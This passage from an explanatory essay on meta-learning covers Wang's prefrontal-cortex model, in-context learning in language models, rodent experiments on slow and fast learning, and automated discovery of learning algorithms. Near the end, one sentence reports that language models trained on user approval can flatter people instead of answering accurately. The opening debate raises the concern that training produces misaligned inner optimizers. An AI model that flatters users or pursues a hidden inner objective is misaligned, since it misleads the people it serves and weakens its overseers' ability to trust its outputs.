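Rohin Shah replied that the result followed from basic RL theory. A good policy for a bandit must depend on past rewards, because the player can't see the payoffs. RL tends to find good policies when it works, so nobody should be surprised that it found one of this kind. Shah accepted the description of the network as having learned a learning algorithm, but saw almost no evidence in its behaviour that the weights encode a search. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, agreed that they had learned nothing new from the result about the internal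 structure of such models.

Scholl asked why, in that case, the result had surprised experienced researchers. Scholl also pointed to the two-step task, where the network seemed to plan ahead, and to similar networks that found their way out of mazes, something that is hard to imagine without some kind of search.

Abram Demski distinguished search from control. A search process considers several options and picks one, whereas a controller, such as a thermostat, keeps a room at the right temperature without comparing any. Demski had drawn this distinction earlier in *Selection vs Control*, where he noted that Hubinger and colleagues count only systems that search internally as optimizers. The bandit network might be closer to a thermostat.

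Demski also saw no sharp boundary between prediction and learning. A model that predicts more rain after a rainy day uses a regularity in the weather. If the regularities keep changing and the model keeps adjusting to them, it starts to resemble a general learning procedure. Demski expected more capable systems to move further towards general learning. Demski concluded that the 2018 result was only slight evidence, but thinking the issue through made Demski expect misaligned inner optimizers to be more common.

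Shah was right about the evidence, since even the two-step task does not require search. A network can infer which second stage is currently more rewarding, then use a learned link from that belief to choose the action that usually leads there. The experiments also give no sign that the networks pursued an objective of their own. But Shah's argument concerns what a good policy must do. How often training will find one is a separate question, as the 36 networks that fell short on the Harlow task show.

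Wang and Shah both treat adjusting to a new task as working out hidden facts from what has happened so far. Wang argues that this connects two areas of research and makes findings in one useful to the other, while Shah sees it as a reason to find the 2018 result unremarkable. Both can be right, since an effect can be predictable in theory and still help to explain what the prefrontal cortex does.

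### In-context learning in language models

Large language models have since made this kind of learning familiar as in-context learning. When a user puts a few examples of a task in the input, the model often does better on the next case, although its weights stay the same. Most of these models are transformers, which draw on the whole input each time they predict the next piece of text. The input therefore serves as the memory, in place of the activity that recurrent networks carry forward. Training on varied text takes the place of the outer loop, though nobody has specified the task distribution.

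Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning is Bayesian. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that transformers trained on artificial tasks come close to the Bayesian predictor, and get closer with more training and longer inputs. Artificial tasks are favourable conditions for this result because the researchers choose the task distribution and can test the model on tasks drawn from it.

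Ordinary language models fail stricter tests of Bayesian prediction. Reordering the examples can change their predictions even when the order carries no information. A Bayesian predictor would ignore the order, so its insect forecast would be the same for 12, 15 and 16 cm as for 16, 12 and 15.

Another test is whether a model's forecasts drift when it treats its own predictions as new data. Suppose the biologist draws an imaginary fourth insect from the forecast and adds it to the sample. The next forecast may be higher or lower than 13.8 cm, but over many draws it should average 13.8. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. In 2024 Falck and colleagues found that language models violated it on several simple tasks, and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general.

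*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that these failures rule out exact Bayesian inference, but argues that a model can fail the tests and still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian one. If each of its predictions stays close to the Bayesian prediction, its total score over a long sequence will be close too. Researchers then need to measure how close a particular model comes, and should also compare it with simpler non-Bayesian methods, which might explain the same predictions.

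The martingale property also bears on Wang's claim about latent states. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), if a model's predictions have this property, they can be described mathematically as beliefs about a hidden quantity, even if the training included no such quantity. Where the predictions drift, that description is only approximate. A language model may therefore learn usefully from its input without holding a consistent belief about which task it faces.

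## The review's questions for researchers and how they have been tested

Neuroscientists usually train an animal first and record from its brain once it performs well. Wang asks them to record during training too, to find out how animals learn the structure of a task as well as how the brain represents it afterwards. She also asks for more precise measurements of the priors that animals bring to an experiment, and of how those priors affect new learning in complex, everyday settings.

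Neuroscientists study animals that already have many useful mental models, and try to discover what those models are and how the brain uses them. AI researchers instead try to build a learner from scratch, usually starting with a network that has random weights and very weak inductive biases. They can design better biases by hand, which has worked well in several areas, or let the network acquire them through meta-learning. With meta-learning, researchers build the process that produces the learner rather than the learner itself. Wang describes this as moving the engineering problem up by one layer of abstraction, and she thinks neuroscience and cognitive science can help most at this higher level.

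When the review appeared, the 2018 model of the prefrontal cortex had little direct support from animal studies. The model predicts that slow changes in the connections between neurons produce a fast learning procedure, which then runs on brain activity alone. Two later experiments bear on this prediction, and both followed the same neurons or brain area throughout training.

### Slow and fast learning in mice

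Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, trained mice to lick one of two spouts. On each trial, one spout had a 60% chance of giving water and the other a 10% chance (or 52.5% and 17.5%). These chances changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Within a session, a mouse had to work out from recent rewards which spout was better, adjusting from trial to trial (the inner loop). Over many sessions, the mice improved at this (the outer loop).

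The researchers first tested whether the outer loop depends on synaptic plasticity, the lasting change in the strength of connections between neurons. They used a virus to give neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, a protein that stops connections from strengthening under blue light but leaves existing ones intact. They switched on the light for three seconds after every choice in 30 consecutive sessions. Five mice with the protein and five littermates without it did about equally well for the first five days. After that, the mice with blocked plasticity chose the better spout less often and made less use of recent rewards. They still learned, but later than their littermates.

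Five other mice learned the task with their plasticity intact. Once these mice were experts, the researchers blocked plasticity in every other session and found no detectable change in how the mice responded to rewards. In another group of expert mice, the researchers instead silenced the area's activity on about 13% of trials, chosen at random. On those trials the mice almost stopped using recent rewards and relied more on a habitual preference for one side.

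The 2018 theory predicts this pattern, since blocking plasticity disturbed the outer loop and silencing activity disturbed the inner one. But the experiment blocked only one kind of plasticity in one area, which is much narrower than freezing all of a network's weights. Other kinds, such as brief changes in how much neurotransmitter a neuron releases, could still have contributed to trial-by-trial learning. With only five expert mice, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

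The mice largely recovered their use of past rewards on the trials after each silencing. If the area's ongoing activity had been the only record of those rewards, silencing the area should have erased it. Other areas therefore probably help to store the record, and Hattori and colleagues also expect several brain regions to be involved.

The researchers trained five recurrent networks on the same task, with weights that changed only between sessions, and the networks found a trick that the mice did not use. A drop stayed at its spout until the animal collected it, so a neglected spout became more and more likely to hold one. On the ninth trial after the last lick, a spout with 10% odds has a drop with probability

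1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61

which is slightly better than the 0.60 at the good spout if the animal has just licked it. The networks learned to alternate between the spouts to exploit this, while the mice showed no such tendency.

The neurons in the mice and the networks also represented different things. As the networks trained, their activity carried more information about the difference in value between the two options. In the mice, signals for the total value of both spouts and for the value of the last choice grew stronger, but the difference signal did not. Their inner loops therefore differed in detail, although both the mice and the networks separate slow learning from fast learning. Hattori and colleagues do not present the network as an accurate model of the brain, and the method that adjusted its weights is not biologically realistic.

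### When a reward is a reason to leave

The mice could do well by following recent rewards. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, gave rats a task in which that strategy was not enough. Their maze had three Y-shaped patches with two ports each, and each port gave food with a probability of 20%, 50% or 80%. For the first week or two, a rat's visits did not affect these probabilities.

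Then the researchers introduced a depletion rule. Each time a rat returned to a port after visiting the other port in the same patch, the port's chance of giving a reward fell to 80% of its previous value. A port that started at 80% had a 64% chance of giving a reward on the second visit and a 51% chance on the third. Visiting another patch restored the starting chances. The researchers reshuffled these between sessions, so each session was a new task with the same rule. Each rat completed about 9,500 trials under the rule, over roughly 32 sessions.

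At first, the rats tended to stay in a patch until the food ran out. After several days, they made short trips from the best patch to a poorer one and then returned, often even when the poorer patch had just given them food. Unlike Harlow's monkeys, which had to learn to stay after a reward, these rats had to learn when to leave after one, so a simple habit of repeating rewarded choices cannot explain the change.

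Throughout this training, the researchers recorded 70 to 500 neurons at a time in each rat's medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline of the brain. On average, single neurons reflected the value of the options and the structure of the task about as strongly on the first day as on days five to seven. However, the way the whole population's activity developed over time changed.

Sun and colleagues trained a decoder, a statistical model that estimates a quantity from neural activity, to estimate the value of switching patches. This value is high when another patch looks better than the current one. On the first day, finding food lowered the decoded value, as expected if the rat took food as a reason to stay. By days five to seven, the value rose after the rat entered a new patch and found food, as if the rat expected the patch to run low. The value also fell when a rat returned to a patch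 it had depleted earlier, before it could know whether there was food. This drop grew with learning in three of the four rats.

The anticipatory drop is good evidence that the activity reflected the rule, because no new reward had arrived to cause it. One concern is that the decoder learned from values produced by a model of the rats' behaviour that already included depletion. The researchers therefore trained the decoder only on trials in which the rat did not switch patches. A separate analysis of the neural activity that did not use the model's values also showed rewards losing their earlier effect.

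The study did not interfere with the brain, so the new activity may accompany the strategy without causing it. It also did not measure synapses, so it cannot show that plasticity produced the change. The results come from four rats. The researchers excluded a fifth, whose training had differed and whose choices the behavioural model fitted poorly.

The two studies largely provide the recordings during training that Wang asked for. Hattori and colleagues provide the causal evidence that Sun and colleagues lack, while the rats' task is a clearer case of learning an abstract rule. But each study used one family of tasks, and neither tested whether the animals would learn a different kind of problem faster. The studies also didn't measure the animals' priors. Food sources in nature often run out and recover, so rats may start with some expectation of this, and the experiment doesn't show how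 much of the rule they had to learn from scratch.

### A theory of learning or a tool for modelling it

Researchers can also study priors by building them into models. In the 2024 version of their article, Binz and colleagues distinguish two uses of meta-learning. One is as a theory of how people or animals become better at learning over time, which is what Harlow studied. The other is as a tool for building a learning algorithm, whose behaviour researchers then compare with that of people. When meta-learning is used as a tool, only the fully trained model matters, and its training need not resemble anything in a person's life.

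Binz and colleagues mainly recommend meta-learning as a research tool. They leave open how long it takes in people and how much of it is due to evolution, development or experience with particular tasks. These questions are close to the ones Wang raised for neuroscience. Even if a trained network makes the same choices as a person, the person may have acquired the same inner loop in a completely different way.

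The main attraction of meta-learning as a research tool is that researchers don't have to guess a prior. For example, an earlier Bayesian model of how people learn relationships between numbers assumed that 98.8% of relationships are linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% of some other form. The model worked well, but nobody knows how common these relationships are in the world. Training a network avoids this guess only if the training examples are representative.

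Some critics doubt that such networks are useful for studying the brain, arguing that they can have billions of free parameters, do not correspond to known mental processes and are hard to prove wrong. These critics prefer models that learn only a few settings within a biologically plausible design, following Doya's work on neuromodulators. In one such model, a module representing the medial prefrontal cortex triggers the release of more dopamine and noradrenaline when rewards decline, and learns to judge whether the benefit justifies the extra effort.

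Binz and colleagues reply that the parameters are not free to fit human data, because training adjusts them to do well at the task. Researchers can also test each model against rival models and neural recordings. They concede that the framework as a whole is harder to falsify, but they think its purpose is to generate useful theories. Their reply answers the charge that the networks fit human behaviour only because they have so many parameters. It doesn't make the networks easier to interpret, and a researcher whose model fails can still change the training tasks and try again.

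Prat and Lamm, in *The hard problem of meta-learning is what-to-learn*, raise the more basic problem of how a learner decides what to learn. In the insect example, the biologist already knows that the task is to predict length, but a real observer who comes across a few unfamiliar insects must first decide whether their length is worth learning about. Evolution settles much of this for animals, and a network that receives a separate measure of success for every task doesn't have to decide what to learn. Prat and Lamm suggest modelling experiments on animals instead of people, because nobody can explain the task to an animal. A sparrow, for instance, has to discover for itself that the colour of the sand indicates where food is.

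Binz and colleagues are sympathetic but do not want to simulate evolution to model human thought. They would rather measure people's priors and goals directly and train networks on the results. Another option is to train networks on realistic problems generated by a large language model. Some of the same researchers did this for category learning, and their network reproduced many known effects in human learning. This is a sensible way to model an adult, and it partly meets Wang's request to measure priors. But it gives the network the products of evolution and experience, so it cannot explain how people came to have them.

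Children may learn differently from adults because they face different problems or because they have less mental capacity. Researchers could use networks to help compare these explanations. They can change a network's training tasks while keeping its size the same, or change its size while keeping the tasks the same, and see which change better reproduces the differences between age groups.

### Automating the outer loop

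AI researchers have automated more of the design work that Wang described. In 2025, Oh and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a meta-learning system had discovered a reinforcement learning algorithm that outperformed several algorithms designed by people. In their system, a population of agents learns Atari games using a neural network as the learning rule. The system then calculates how a small change to the rule would have improved the agents' learning, makes that change, and repeats the process.

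The inner loop trains the agents, and the outer loop gradually improves the rule. The agents learn by changing their weights, so the system belongs with the learned update rules in Wang's list of methods. The discovered algorithm improved as the researchers added more training environments and computing power. It also outperformed human-designed algorithms on some benchmarks that were not used in training, which is a stronger result than doing well on the original games.

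People still determined much of the outcome. They defined the range of algorithms the system could search, which ruled out radically different ideas about RL. The games also came with a score to maximize, so the system did not have to solve Prat and Lamm's problem of what to learn. Many real tasks have no reliable score. Language models that learn from users' approval, for example, can end up flattering people instead of answering accurately.

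*Nested Learning*, a paper from December 2025, applies the idea of several timescales to the design of a single model, ordering its parts by how often they update. This resembles Wang's diagram, but her argument also requires the slow parts to make the fast parts better at learning. Researchers can check this only by testing how quickly the model learns something new.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that people still do most of the work of making AI systems learn. Engineers collect and filter the data, choose what each stage of training should reward, and decide the order of the stages. If conditions then differ too much from the training data, experts have to adapt or rebuild the model. In Wang's diagram, human researchers would take the place that evolution has for animals, much as in Steven Byrnes's analogy.

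Dupoux and colleagues propose a system that would take over this work. One part would learn by observing, as infants do when they come to specialize in human faces by about nine months and lose the ability to tell monkey faces apart. Another would learn by acting, as children do when they learn to walk. A controller would decide when to use each part and which data to learn from. An outer loop inspired by evolution would shape the controller and the starting state of both parts. They present a roadmap and do not report a working system of this kind.

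They also write that current models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed. That is too strong if in-context learning counts, although what a model learns in context does not carry over to a new input unless someone saves the relevant information or retrains the model.
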